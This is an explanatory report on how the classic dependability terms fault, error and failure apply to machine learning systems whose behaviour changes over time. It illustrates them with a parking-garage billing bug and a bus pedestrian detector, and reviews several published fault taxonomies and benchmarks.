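# Fault, Error and Failure in Machine Learning Systems Whose Behaviour Changes Over Time

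## What fault, error and failure mean in classic dependability

Dependability engineering is the study of how computing systems break down and what their builders can do about it. Engineers explain a breakdown as a chain in which a fault causes an error, and the error becomes a failure if it reaches the user. They trace the chain back from a breakdown to find something they can repair, and forward from a known weakness to see what harm it might do.

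Machine learning systems fit the chain of fault, error and failure awkwardly. They learn their rules from examples rather than getting them from a programmer, and their behaviour can change after release because somebody updates them or because the world around them changes. To call an answer a failure, people need some idea of the right answer, which for these systems may be hard to write down or may change from one year to the next. Researchers disagree about whether the old vocabulary is adequate, and the disagreement often depends on distinctions in the definitions that people ignore in everyday speech.

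The dominant definitions in classical engineering come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The paper came out of an effort that began in 1980, when specialist groups from the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on terminology. A synthesis appeared in 1985 and a book in 1992. The 2004 version is meant to cover everything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators and users.

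### From function to fault

In this scheme, a system is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, so a chip, a program and a person all qualify. Its function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), which works in the same tradition, defines a specification as an agreed description of how the system should respond to any input from any starting state, and how soon. Such a complete specification is hard to write even for ordinary software.

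Service is the system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and the user may be a person or another machine. Service is correct when it implements the system's function. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's total state, whether visible to the user or internal, that may later lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so calling something a fault is a judgement about what caused the error.

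Avižienis and colleagues deliberately define failure relative to a system's function rather than the written description of that function. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes the function badly, in which case the fault is in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable". The next section covers the dispute over whether these definitions still assume a fixed specification.

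The definition needs the phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" because every cause has a further cause. The program was wrong because the programmer made a mistake, the programmer made a mistake because the deadline was short, and so on without end. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, explains that fault is "a concept that serves to stop recursion". People stop at different points, depending on what they can fix. When the same machine breaks, a repair shop might blame a circuit board, a developer the board's design, and a semiconductor physicist a flaw in the material.

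### The chain in a parking garage

Suppose a garage runs a program that charges drivers two euros an hour. One component calculates how long a car stayed, and another uses that time to calculate the price. The programmer wrote the first component to subtract the hour of entry from the hour of exit.

For a car that arrives at 9 and leaves at 12, the subtraction correctly gives three hours. The bad line of code runs hundreds of times a day without doing harm. It is a dormant fault until the program receives an input that exposes it. Engineers call such an input the activation pattern, and here it is any stay that crosses midnight.

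One night a driver arrives at 22:00 and leaves at 1:00. The program computes 1 − 22 and stores a stay of −21 hours. The fault is now active, and the stored −21 is an error, though it is not yet visible outside the program. The pricing component then multiplies −21 by two and stores a price of −42 euros, so the first error has led to a second, which is called propagation. When the exit display shows −42 euros to a driver who owes 6 euros, the program no longer delivers correct service and has therefore failed.

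The terms also apply to individual components. The component that calculates the stay failed when it passed −21 to the next component, and this failure was an external fault for the component that received the number. The program as a whole still contains only an error. The same relation holds between systems. If another firm's payment terminal takes the −42 and credits the driver's card with 42 euros, the terminal has failed too, and its failure is an external fault for the bank. This can happen only if the terminal has a fault of its own, in this case that it accepts negative amounts. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "vulnerability" for an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage.

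Many errors never reach a user. A driver with a monthly pass pays nothing at the exit, so the program never uses the −42, and the next car's price overwrites it. Redundancy can also stop an error, whether or not a designer added it for that purpose. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives a hardware example, an AND gate with one input stuck at 0. An AND gate is a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so the defect produces an error only when both inputs should be 1. It produces a failure only if that error then makes the system decide wrongly.

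The midnight fault is easy to reproduce by entering a late arrival and an early departure. Most development faults left in large, complex software are harder to reproduce because they activate only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests. The 2004 paper calls these elusive, or soft, faults.

### Kinds of fault

The classification has eight viewpoints, each of which divides faults into two classes. *Threats to dependability*, a set of university lecture slides on the 2004 paper, covers them in turn.

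| Viewpoint | Classes | The midnight fault |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development (while people build or modify the system) or operational (during service) | Development |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal |
| Phenomenological cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious |
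| Intent | Deliberate (a bad decision) or non-deliberate (an unnoticed mistake) | Non-deliberate |
| Capability | Accidental, or the result of incompetence | Accidental, unless an inquiry finds otherwise |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent |

Eight two-way splits allow 256 combinations. Most make no sense, since a cosmic ray, for example, cannot have intent. Avižienis and colleagues found 31 that were likely to occur and sorted them into three overlapping groups: development faults, which arise during development; physical faults, which affect hardware; and interaction faults, which come from outside the system. For example, a production defect in a chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

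For systems that learn, the most important distinctions are the phase of creation and the system boundary, and the most important groups are development and interaction faults. Later sections rarely discuss physical faults. The 2004 paper counts every modification during a system's working life as maintenance, and maintenance as development, so a fault introduced by an update in the system's fifth year is still a development fault.

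The classic scheme also includes two less familiar classes of fault. In the first, developers sometimes introduce a fault on purpose but without malice, usually as a trade-off for speed, convenience or cost, and often nobody recognises the decision as a fault until a failure follows. The second is software ageing, in which errors such as unreleased memory or rounding errors accumulate while a program runs, until it slows down or stops. The classic scheme therefore already covered systems that get worse without any change to their code. In these cases the running program's internal state degrades, and operators can clear it before it causes a failure.

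### Kinds of failure, and when a system is still dependable

Failures are also classified by domain, detectability, consistency and consequences. The domain is content if the service delivers the wrong information, or timing if it delivers information too early or too late. When both go wrong, the service either halts or becomes erratic. Detectability is whether the system warns its user of the failure. The warning mechanism can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. In a system with several users, consistency is whether they all perceive the same wrong service. Consequences range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Engineers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity.

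The −42 euros on the display is a minor content failure that came with no warning. Learned models tend to fail in a similar way: the wrong answer arrives on time, in the usual format, and looks like any other. The consequences, however, are not always minor. Later sections therefore return to the viewpoints of content, detectability and consequences.

None of this yet settles whether the garage's program is any good. Avižienis and colleagues offer two definitions of dependability. The original one is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, and it puts the weight on having reasons for the trust. They added an alternative because real systems do fail, and a definition ought to help decide when a failing system has stopped being dependable. On the alternative definition, dependability is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than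 is acceptable. If one stay in five hundred crosses midnight, the program fails once in five hundred times, and the garage's owner may or may not be able to live with that. When failures exceed the acceptable level, the system suffers what the paper calls a dependability failure. (Laprie later extended the idea to systems that face change, under the name resilience.)

Somebody has to set the acceptable level, and may set it badly. The paper's example is the AAS, a project to replace the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States. Its original requirements allowed complete outages of three seconds a year; the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much. The project as first conceived wasted 1.5 billion dollars. Avižienis and colleagues class an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault in the dependability specification, which sets the goals for the system's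 availability, safety and other attributes.

### Four means

Engineers have four ways of dealing with faults, and they need all of them, since each works imperfectly.

Fault prevention keeps faults from arising. A coding rule that programs must store full dates, not just hours, would have prevented the fault in the garage's program.

Fault removal finds and corrects faults that enter a system despite efforts to prevent them. It starts with verification, which checks the system against stated conditions, followed by diagnosis and correction. Verification is then repeated, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Testers can almost never try every possible input. They also face the oracle problem, which is the need to decide whether each output is right. For development faults, the usual reference is the specification, which works well if one exists.

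Fault tolerance is meant to prevent the errors caused by remaining faults from becoming failures. The system detects an error and then recovers by returning to an earlier saved state, moving to a new state free of the error, or using redundant information to correct it. In the garage, a check that refuses negative prices and calls an attendant would be enough. A majority vote among three identical copies of the program will guard against a failing chip, but it won't catch the midnight error because all three copies compute the same wrong price, −21. To tolerate reproducible development faults, designers need separately designed versions of the same function, an approach called design diversity.

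Fault forecasting estimates how many faults a system contains, how often they will cause failures and how serious the consequences will be. One method is to test the system on inputs that resemble those of real operation and count the failures. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close that resemblance is. If the garage introduces a cheap overnight rate, many more cars will stay past midnight, and a program that failed once in five hundred stays may fail once in twenty, even though its code has not changed.

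The later argument that every learned model is faulty relies mainly on fault tolerance. Fault forecasting matters wherever somebody proposes an acceptable rate of failure, and the oracle problem comes up often.

### The rival order

Many software engineers use the same words in a different order, in which a person's error leaves a fault in the program and the fault produces a failure. In the garage example, the error would be the programmer forgetting about midnight, and the fault would be the resulting line of code.

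This order appears in the international vocabulary of systems and software engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 (2017). Its first sense of "error" is a human action that produces an incorrect result, and its first sense of "fault" is the manifestation of an error in software. But the vocabulary collects definitions from many other standards and also includes the opposite order, so an engineer can cite it for either usage. Another sense of "error" is an erroneous state of the system, and another sense of "fault" is a defect that could result in an error if something activates it, which is close to the 2004 definition. IEEE SA, the standards arm of the IEEE, lists a new draft of the vocabulary among its current projects.

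The same confusion appears in work on AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards and fields, and adopts the definitions in 24765 in the hope that others will too. But the 24765 definition of "error" covers both erroneous states and human actions, so readers still have to work out from context which is meant.

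The two orders describe the same events, but the human-error order starts one step earlier. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell connect them by treating the programmer as a system too. An error in the programmer's reasoning leads to a failure to write the correct instruction, and that failure is the dormant fault in the program.

From here on, this report uses the 2004 order of terms. A fault comes first, an error is a wrong part of the system's state, and a programmer's slip is called a human mistake. The advantage of this order is that it gives a separate name to what has gone wrong inside the system before any user notices, which is where fault tolerance has to act.

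### Machine learning terms

Suppose the garage's operator also wants to forecast how many spaces will be free at a given hour. No programmer knows a rule for calculating this, so the operator uses machine learning.

*Training* is the process in which an algorithm adjusts a set of numbers until they reproduce the outcomes in past examples as closely as possible, here the garage's records of weekday, hour, weather and free spaces. The *model* is the result, the trained component that turns an input into an output; the system is the model plus the software, data supply and people around it. A wrong forecast is thus a failure of the model but only an error in the system, until a driver or an operator relies on it. (Practitioners also speak of a model's "error rate", by which they mean the share of its outputs that are wrong.)

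A *test set* is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training so they can check the model on new cases. The result estimates the model's performance on similar inputs from the same period.

*Retraining* means training a model again on newer data and replacing the old model with the new one. Under the 2004 taxonomy, this is maintenance, and any fault introduced with the new data or the new model is a development fault.

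*Input drift* is a change over time in how often different inputs occur. If the garage starts to open on Sundays, the model has to forecast for a day that rarely appears in its records, although the right forecast for a wet Tuesday morning has not changed.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the right output for a given input. For example, a wet Tuesday morning that used to fill a parking garage leaves it half empty after the office block next door closes. If *x* is the input and *y* the right output, input drift is a change in the probability P(*x*), and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each output given the input. Either can cause *decay*, in which an unchanged model performs worse as the world becomes less like its training data.

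## Why the classic definitions need a settled specification

Anyone who knows the garage's tariff can see that a price of −42 euros is wrong. The forecasting model is harder to judge because there is no equivalent of the tariff to check its predictions against. If it predicts 40 free spaces for a wet Tuesday morning and drivers find 31, somebody has to decide whether being nine spaces out is a failure.

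This difference is the basis of an argument against using the classic terms for machine learning. Fault is defined in terms of error, error in terms of failure, and failure in terms of correct service. Engineers usually use the specification to determine what correct service is. If nobody has written one, or if it keeps changing, they can't say whether the service was correct, so they can't say whether the system contained an error or a fault. On this view, all three terms require a fixed specification, which learned systems rarely have.

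Research on machine learning bugs also depends on a specification. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) starts from an older definition of a software bug as a problem that causes a disparity between defined requirements and developed functionality. It then defines a machine learning bug as a difference between the existing and the required behaviour of a machine learning component. The second definition omits the word "defined", but no one can apply it without knowing which behaviour is required.

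### How far the argument holds

The classic texts already allow for a bad specification, since they judge failure against the system's function. Avižienis and colleagues list omissions, misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typographical mistakes among the typical specification faults. In their earlier report, they trace an omission from fault to failure. A specifier reasons badly and leaves out part of what the system should do. The builders, working from the specification, leave it out too. The system then fails the first time an input requires the missing part.

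Avižienis and colleagues don't assume that a specification stays the same. Microprocessor makers keep finding development faults for as long as a chip is in use, and they publish them in periodic updates to its specification. Avižienis and colleagues count changes to a specification as a cause of failed projects only when users ask for too many. They also accept some failures and want engineers to understand attributes such as reliability and safety in a probabilistic sense.

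The argument is only partly right, because the classic definitions can cope with a specification that is wrong, gets revised or tolerates some failures. But they do require people to be able to agree, at least afterwards, on what the system ought to have done. The specification can change, as long as it is settled when the system's behaviour is judged. If the garage's owner raises the price to three euros from the first of March, for example, nobody doubts which price was right on which day.

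Machine learning can still fall short of the weaker demand. A model may be correct only on average, its requirement may consist of examples with no underlying rule, and what people want from it may change without anyone setting a date for the change.

### Correctness that holds only on average

Suppose a bus company fits its buses with a pedestrian detector, which consists of a camera and a trained model. The model lists the people in each image, and the detector warns the driver about everyone on the list. The detector misses 1% of people by day and 5% by night. The company's limit for the overall miss rate is 2%. When the company releases the detector, 90% of the people its buses meet appear by day, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, which is within the limit.

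Suppose the detector doesn't warn a driver about a man at a crossing. Whether this is a failure depends on the detector's specified function. If it must warn about every person, the miss is a failure, and the 2% limits how often such failures may happen. But a single miss is not a failure if the function is to warn about at least 98% of people. The 2004 definitions fit the first reading better because they treat a failure as an event. Engineers who know that no model will catch everyone have a reason to prefer the second, and a later section covers a proposal to define failure as a violation of a statistical requirement.

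The second reading also makes failure harder to observe. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a paper on the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, points out that developers have only a statistical guarantee for their estimate of a model's error rate. Even a perfect estimate may not match what happens in operation, because the true rate is defined over infinitely many cases and a vehicle meets a finite number. For example, if the detector's true miss rate is exactly 1.4%, about one in twenty batches of 1,000 people will still contain more than 20 misses by chance. An inspector who looks at such a batch will wrongly conclude that the detector has exceeded its limit.

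The missed man also raises the question of who is responsible. Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that software developers escaped blame by calling their mistakes "bugs", as if bugs were a natural hazard. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) revisit her argument and find that machine learning has made this excuse more plausible. Misclassification is part of how statistical models work, and many experts would call it a feature. Developers distrust a model with perfect accuracy, because it has probably memorised its training data.

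Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it reaches 94% in use, the developers can say they expected every wrong diagnosis. If it does much worse, they can blame a "bug" rather than admit to negligence, a model that generalises poorly or a shift in the data. Either way, nobody has to answer for a missed cancer. They add that what counts as unavoidable changes with technology. Some bugs that were once unavoidable are now careless because debugging tools have improved, while learned models make new mistakes that developers can call unavoidable.

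The classic vocabulary resolves part of this complaint. On the first reading of the function, a wrong diagnosis is a service failure even if somebody expected it. Such failures are acceptable under the dependability specification if they are rare enough, but they are still failures. It is less clear what caused them. An engineer can trace the garage's midnight price to a line of code, but she may have nothing comparable to point to for one missed person within the expected 1.4%. She could name the training data, the choice of model or the decision to release a detector with a known miss rate. All of these fit the definition of a fault as a "hypothesized" cause, so a person who wants to avoid blame can pick among them.

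### Requirements made of examples

The bus company would have trouble specifying what a person looks like in an image. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) examines this problem, using automated driving as its main case. In conventional engineering, people state requirements, derive a design from them and verify the result against them. In machine learning, developers typically split one dataset into training and test sets without specifying which situations the model has to handle.

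Kuwajima and colleagues call this a lack of requirements specification. The training and test sets resemble each other because they come from the same source, but their resemblance to the data in operation is either unknown or simply assumed, and it can weaken with time. The design also lacks a specification. A model has far too many parameters for engineers to specify by hand, so there is no written description of how its parts are supposed to produce the right answer.

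The proposed remedy is to use the test data as the requirements specification, and the training data, together with the recorded training settings, in place of the design specification. The parties should agree on the make-up of the test data at the start of development. In the example given, the specification first describes the environment: 40% of the test data comes from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. It then sets a target for each condition. By day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because pedestrians are common then and have priority; by night it must recognise 85% of each.

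Under this arrangement, the classic scheme can classify a wrong label in the test set as a fault in the specification and a wrong label in the training set as a fault in the design. The arrangement also explains why the usual practice of drawing both sets from the same source is risky. If neither set contains a person with an umbrella, the test can't reveal what the training left out, much as a vote among three identical copies of the garage program can't reveal the midnight fault.

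But examples define the right answer only for the cases they include. When the detector encounters a person unlike anyone in the test set, somebody has to judge whether the requirement covers that person. Kuwajima and colleagues accept that a specification for such a system will never be complete. They advise engineers to write as much of it as they can in words and cover the rest with sample data.

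They also examined how the missing specifications affect an existing standard, SQuaRE (the ISO/IEC 25000 series), which breaks software quality down into measures, most of them ratios of two countable elements. Functional correctness, for instance, is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. For a pedestrian detector, B is unclear because detecting a child, an old man and a woman with a bag could count as one function or three. A is also unclear, because a tiny change in the image can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

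Kuwajima and colleagues checked each of the 366 elements defined in SQuaRE to see whether any of four characteristics of machine learning models would make it hard to measure. The characteristics were the lack of a requirements specification, of a design specification, of robustness and of transparency. They found problems in 20 of the 1,464 combinations of element and characteristic: 15 in product quality, 3 in data quality and 2 in quality in use. The lack of a requirements specification accounted for eight of the 20, and the lack of robustness for seven.

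The problem for the old standard is larger than 1.4% (20 out of 1,464) suggests, because the affected elements include those for whether the system does its job and how often it fails. A test may miss rare cases and so count too few failures. However, these figures come from three engineers who read the definitions but did not try the measures on a working system.

The standard has since changed in the direction they pointed to, with an extension for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, the drafters modified the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Another summary, *ISO 25059*, describes a new quality, functional adaptability, as the degree to which a system can accurately acquire information from data or its own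 past actions and use it in later predictions. ISO lists a second edition as a draft in its enquiry phase. Under the extension, correctness may be partial and some changes in behaviour count as a merit. But users still have to find their own reference for judging whether a system has acquired information "accurately".

### One detector, four changes

The bus company's detector shows what this means in practice. Each row below the first changes one thing from the state at release.

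| State | Misses by day | Misses by night | Share of people by day | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1% | 5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| Dirty lens | 3% | 8% | 90% | 3.5% |
| More night buses | 1% | 5% | 60% | 2.6% |
| Scooter riders count as people | 1% (riders 50%) | 5% (riders 50%) | 90% | about 2.4% |
| Retrained model | 1.5% | 2% | 90% | 1.55% |

The dirty lens lowers data quality, and the classic terms handle it well. The dirt is a natural, external fault that lasts until somebody cleans the lens. It causes an error, first a blurred image and then a list with a person missing, and the failure is that the driver gets no warning. An external fault needs a vulnerability to cause harm, so an engineer will also look for an internal fault, such as training only on clean images or having no check for dirt. With a miss rate of 3.5%, the detector is over its limit, so it has also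 suffered a dependability failure. The cause of a single miss can remain uncertain. If dirt never helps detection, 40% of the misses (1.4 of every 3.5) would have happened with a clean lens too, and nobody can tell from the list alone which ones.

The extra night buses have not changed the detector or how it treats any given person, by day or by night, but its miss rate has risen to 2.6% because more of the people it must detect are hard to see. This is input drift. Under the classic definitions, there are at least three candidates for the fault, and each suggests a different repair. The weakness at night may have been a development fault from the start, in which case the company should retrain the model. The fault may be in the dependability specification, which described an environment in which 90% of people are encountered by day; Avižienis and colleagues explicitly allow for omissions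 of this kind. Or the fault may be the planners' bad decision to extend the timetable without checking the detector, in which case the company should take the detector off the night routes.

The error is even harder to find. Every missed person still leaves a wrong list in the detector's memory. But nothing in the memory corresponds to the rise from 1.4% to 2.6%, because a rate over many encounters is not part of the system's state at any moment. The detector crosses its limit when the share of people encountered by day falls below 75%, and no single encounter marks the crossing. In their earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues aptly call a dependability failure a "meta-failure", but they do not describe a preceding meta-error that fault tolerance could catch.

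Whether this counts as a new failure also depends on how the company wrote its limit. If the company had required the detector to miss at most 2% of people by day and at most 2% by night, following the approach of Kuwajima and colleagues, the detector would have broken the requirement on the day of its release, when it already missed 5% of people at night. The longer timetable would then have made an existing failure more frequent.

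The scooter riders raise a different problem. They make up 2% of the people on the road, both by day and by night, and the detector misses half of them. The company's miss rate was 1.4% when it did not count them. Counting them raises the rate to 0.98 × 1.4% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2.4%, even though neither the model nor the street has changed.

If the company always meant the detector to protect everybody on the road, the specification was incomplete from the start and the detector has been failing unnoticed. If the company took on scooter riders as a new duty in March, missing a rider counts as a failure only from then on, even if the image, the list and the lack of a warning in the driver's cab are the same as in February. In that case it is hard to say when the fault arose. The classic scheme separates faults that people introduced during development from faults that occurred during operation,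 but here the only event is that somebody amended a document. In practice there may not even be a document. Scooters become common, the public starts to expect buses to stop for them, and the company doesn't realise that its detector is meant to cover riders until a bus hits one.

Retraining is the only one of the four changes that leaves the detector within its limit. The new model misses 1.5% of people by day and 2% by night, so the overall rate is 1.55%. That is slightly worse than at release, but the new model will stay within 2% whatever the mix of day and night, which the old one could not do. Out of 100,000 people, 90,000 appear by day, and the number missed among them rises from 900 to 1,350. The new model therefore misses at least 450 people whom the old one would have detected. Kuwajima and colleagues connect such side effects with the lack of a design specification. Engineers can't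 confine a change to one part of a model, because retraining may alter all of it.

Whether those 450 misses result from a fault depends on the specification. Under the limit of 2% they do not, because the detector meets its requirement. If the function is to warn about every person, each miss is a failure, but so were the old model's 500 misses at night, of which only 200 remain. Repeating the checks after a repair, which Avižienis and colleagues call non-regression verification, would stop the new model if the company required it to pass every test that the old one passed. But the definition of failure compares the service only with the function, not with an earlier version. On the wording alone, the company can therefore tell a driver who had learned to trust the daytime warnings that nothing has gone wrong.

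## The view that the classic terms hold and only the list of faults must grow

Many researchers who debug learned systems keep the 2004 definitions and add new entries to the list of faults. They can accept that it is sometimes hard to say whether a model has failed. But once people agree that it has, somebody can usually find and fix a cause, and that cause counts as a fault under the existing definitions.

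The bus company's pedestrian detector shows how well this can work. The people who labelled the training images may have overlooked pedestrians under umbrellas, so the model learned to ignore them. The engineers may have chosen a bad loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for each wrong answer during training. If it penalizes a missed person no more than a false alarm, the model will miss more people than a bus company should accept. Or the company may have planned to retrain the model every spring but never scheduled it. In each case, somebody can name the cause and remove it.

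The umbrella labels fit easily into the classic chain of fault, error and failure. They are a human-made development fault that lies dormant until someone with an umbrella crosses the road. The error is a list that omits that person, and the failure is that the driver gets no warning.

A fault in the detector can originate in images that never leave the company's office, because one system's failure can be another system's fault. Training is also a system, and its service is to deliver a model. The wrong labels are a fault in its input. Training fails when it delivers a model that ignores umbrellas, and that failure is a dormant fault in the detector.

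Another argument for keeping the classic terms is practical. When a system fails to detect a person, the cause may be a bad label, a software bug or a defective chip. Engineers who investigate the failure don't know in advance which it is, so they need one vocabulary for all three.

### Six layers of causes

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) give the widest version of the longer list in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*. They reviewed 160 papers and code repositories from 2001 to 2024 and sorted the faults into six layers. They also checked which kinds of fault existing tools can produce for fault injection, in which engineers insert faults on purpose to see whether the system can handle them. The last two columns of the table count the kinds they compared.

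| Layer | What it contains | Example of a fault | Kinds of fault | Kinds no tool injects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | What users and other programs deal with directly | An outdated model | 9 | 2 |
| Model | The model and its training | An unsuitable loss function | 10 | 0 |
| Framework | Software for building models, such as PyTorch | A call that the installed version does not support | 6 | 4 |
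| Toolkit | Software that connects the framework to the hardware | Two processes that write to the same memory in an unpredictable order | 11 | 5 |
| Platform | Software that schedules jobs and shares out resources | A wrong configuration | 11 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Processors, networks and machines | A bit that radiation flips | 10 | 4 |

Yu and colleagues take their definition of failure from the 2004 paper and apply it to AI services that users can't reach or that produce text with the wrong meaning. They define a fault as the root cause of a failure. Their examples are flawed algorithms, poor model design and low-quality data, whether in training or in use.

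They do not define error, which makes faults and failures easy to mix up. The survey's table for the service layer lists defective code, data drift (another name for input drift) and concept drift in a column headed "Failure", although the text calls them faults. The phrase "root cause" also implies that the search for causes has a definite end, whereas the 2004 wording leaves people to decide where it stops.

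The survey does show that the classic terms apply widely. Its opening examples are more than 100 failures during Meta's training of the language model OPT-175B, and 173 outages of ChatGPT in 2023. A service that people can't reach has clearly failed, even without a subtle specification. The same is true of most faults in the lower four layers, so they are weak evidence on whether the classic terms suit a model that gives a wrong answer.

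Across the six layers, the tools cannot simulate 21 of the 57 kinds of fault, including some important ones. Yu and colleagues cite a study of deep learning jobs in which graphics processors running out of memory caused 65% of the failures specific to deep learning, yet none of the tools they compare for the infrastructure layer can simulate this. The tools also miss two kinds of fault in the service layer, one of which includes outdated models. Engineers can simulate gradual or sudden drift in the data, but no tool in the comparison simulates a company's failure to retrain its model.

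### What developers report

Yu and colleagues gathered faults from other people's papers, whereas Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, collected them from developers. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers of simple computing units. Their premise is that the network in a deep learning system can misbehave even when the code has no bugs, for instance because of a badly chosen training setting or an unbalanced training set.

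Their first source was material written by users of three popular frameworks, TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. They took 477 discussions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 582 reports and code changes from GitHub, where developers share their code. At least two of the researchers read each item and labelled the root cause of the problem. Only 149 of the 1,059 items described a fault specific to deep learning. The others concerned ordinary programming errors, had no cause the researchers could trace, or were irrelevant.

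Humbatova and colleagues then interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners, for 37 minutes on average, beginning with an open question about the problems and bugs they had met in developing such systems. The interviews yielded another 226 mentions of faults. Together, the written record and the interviews gave 375 instances of 92 types of fault, and 27 of the types came only from the interviews. The written record contained no faults attributed to a lack of training data, but the topic came up 14 times in the interviews. Wrong labels came up once in the record and 12 times in the interviews. Humbatova and colleagues point out that developers usually can't solve a training problem by posting a question online.

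The 92 types fall into five main categories:

- *Model*: the wrong type of network, or too many or too few layers.
- *Tensors and inputs*: arrays of numbers (tensors) with the wrong shape, or data in the wrong format.
- *Training*: the largest category, which covers the quality and preparation of the data, the loss function, the training settings and the way developers test the result.
- *GPU usage*: mistakes in the use of graphics processors.
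- *API*: wrong calls to the framework's functions.

To validate the taxonomy, the researchers asked 21 other developers whether they had met each of 15 groups of faults. For 13 of the groups, at least half of the developers said yes. Problems with training data were the most common, at 95%. Of the developers who had met them, 61% called them critical and 78% said they took a lot of effort to fix. Even the least common group, which covers missing, redundant or wrong layers, was at 24%. The sample was small, and 13 of the 21 developers were personal contacts of the researchers. The survey didn't test whether two developers would put the same fault in the same category.

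This is good evidence for the view's central claim, because it shows that developers trace bad behaviour to causes in the data and the training process, and repair those causes. But all 15 groups concern building a model, and none covers a model that was good at release and has since decayed. This gap does not mean that decay is rare, since the sources and the opening interview question both favour problems that arise during development.

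A harder problem is that several entries on the list are choices that could have been better, such as a "suboptimal" network structure. One interviewee changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model, by a factor of 10 or 100, and accuracy changed by as much as 10% to 15%. If every setting short of the best is a fault, every model has faults, because nobody can try all the settings. Counting a setting as a fault only if it keeps the model from meeting its requirement avoids this, but then the longer list depends on a specification as much as the short one did.

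### Sorting defects by stage and severity

A team can't tell from a list of 92 types what to fix first. *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)* (Alannsary, 2025) addresses this problem by extending Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme from 1992. Teams that use the older scheme record several attributes of each defect, including its type, trigger and severity, and which quality of the product it harms. They use the pattern across many defects to identify which stage of development needs attention.

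Alannsary's scheme adds an attribute called AI, which has four values. Data covers problems with training or test data, Learning covers faults in the training process, Thinking covers faults in inference, logic or decision-making, and Not Related covers ordinary software defects. The abstract lists the first three as separate attributes. The scheme also adds the level "Catastrophic", for failures such as a fatal misdiagnosis, above the existing Critical, High, Medium and Low. A rater chooses a level by considering how critical the application is, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the failure affects the whole system or a single output.

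For the case study, Alannsary used defects from a published benchmark rather than examining one working system. The benchmark, Defects4ML, contains 100 faults, and Alannsary chose the 42 that came from GitHub and involved Keras. Two unnamed annotators classified them after a two-hour training session, and a third expert settled disagreements. The two annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

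| AI attribute | Defects | Severity | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 18 | Catastrophic | 9 |
| Thinking | 14 | Critical | 10 |
| Not Related | 8 | High | 12 |
| Data | 2 | Medium | 11 |
| | | Low | 0 |

The annotators agreed well, but some of the labels are doubtful. All 14 Thinking defects are choices about the structure of the network, such as the wrong type of layer. A developer makes these choices before training begins, so a team that took the label literally would look for the problem too late in the process. The low count for Data probably reflects the source, since Humbatova and colleagues heard about data problems mainly in interviews and found few on GitHub.

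The severity ratings are harder to accept. One of Alannsary's examples of a catastrophic defect is a wrong loss function that causes permanent divergence, meaning the model never settles on good answers. But a developer can correct the formula and train again. He rates Keras as software of medium criticality, yet more than a fifth of the defects are in the top severity level. He also reports a link between Learning defects and high severity but gives no statistical test for it. In the classic scheme, severity belongs to failures, because the same fault can have very different consequences. A wrong loss function might cause bad film recommendations in one product and a road death in another.

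### How real the collected faults are

Researchers have assembled benchmarks of faulty programs and their repairs to test fault-finding tools. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five of these benchmarks, including Defects4ML. They started with 490 faults and set aside 185, for example because the source had disappeared or the "fault" was a beginner's question. They then checked the remaining 305 against four conditions: the faulty code had to match the code in the original report, the repair had to match the reported repair, the training data had to be the data named in the report, and the data had to be realistic.

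Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four. The faulty code matched its source in 53% of cases, and the repair matched in 73%. In one case, a programmer asked on Stack Overflow why a model of chemical toxicity never predicted negative numbers. The post included a short list of correct values. The benchmark's builders didn't have the original data, so they arranged those values in eight columns and used them as the training set. The reconstructed program contains the fault from the post, but the task no longer makes sense.

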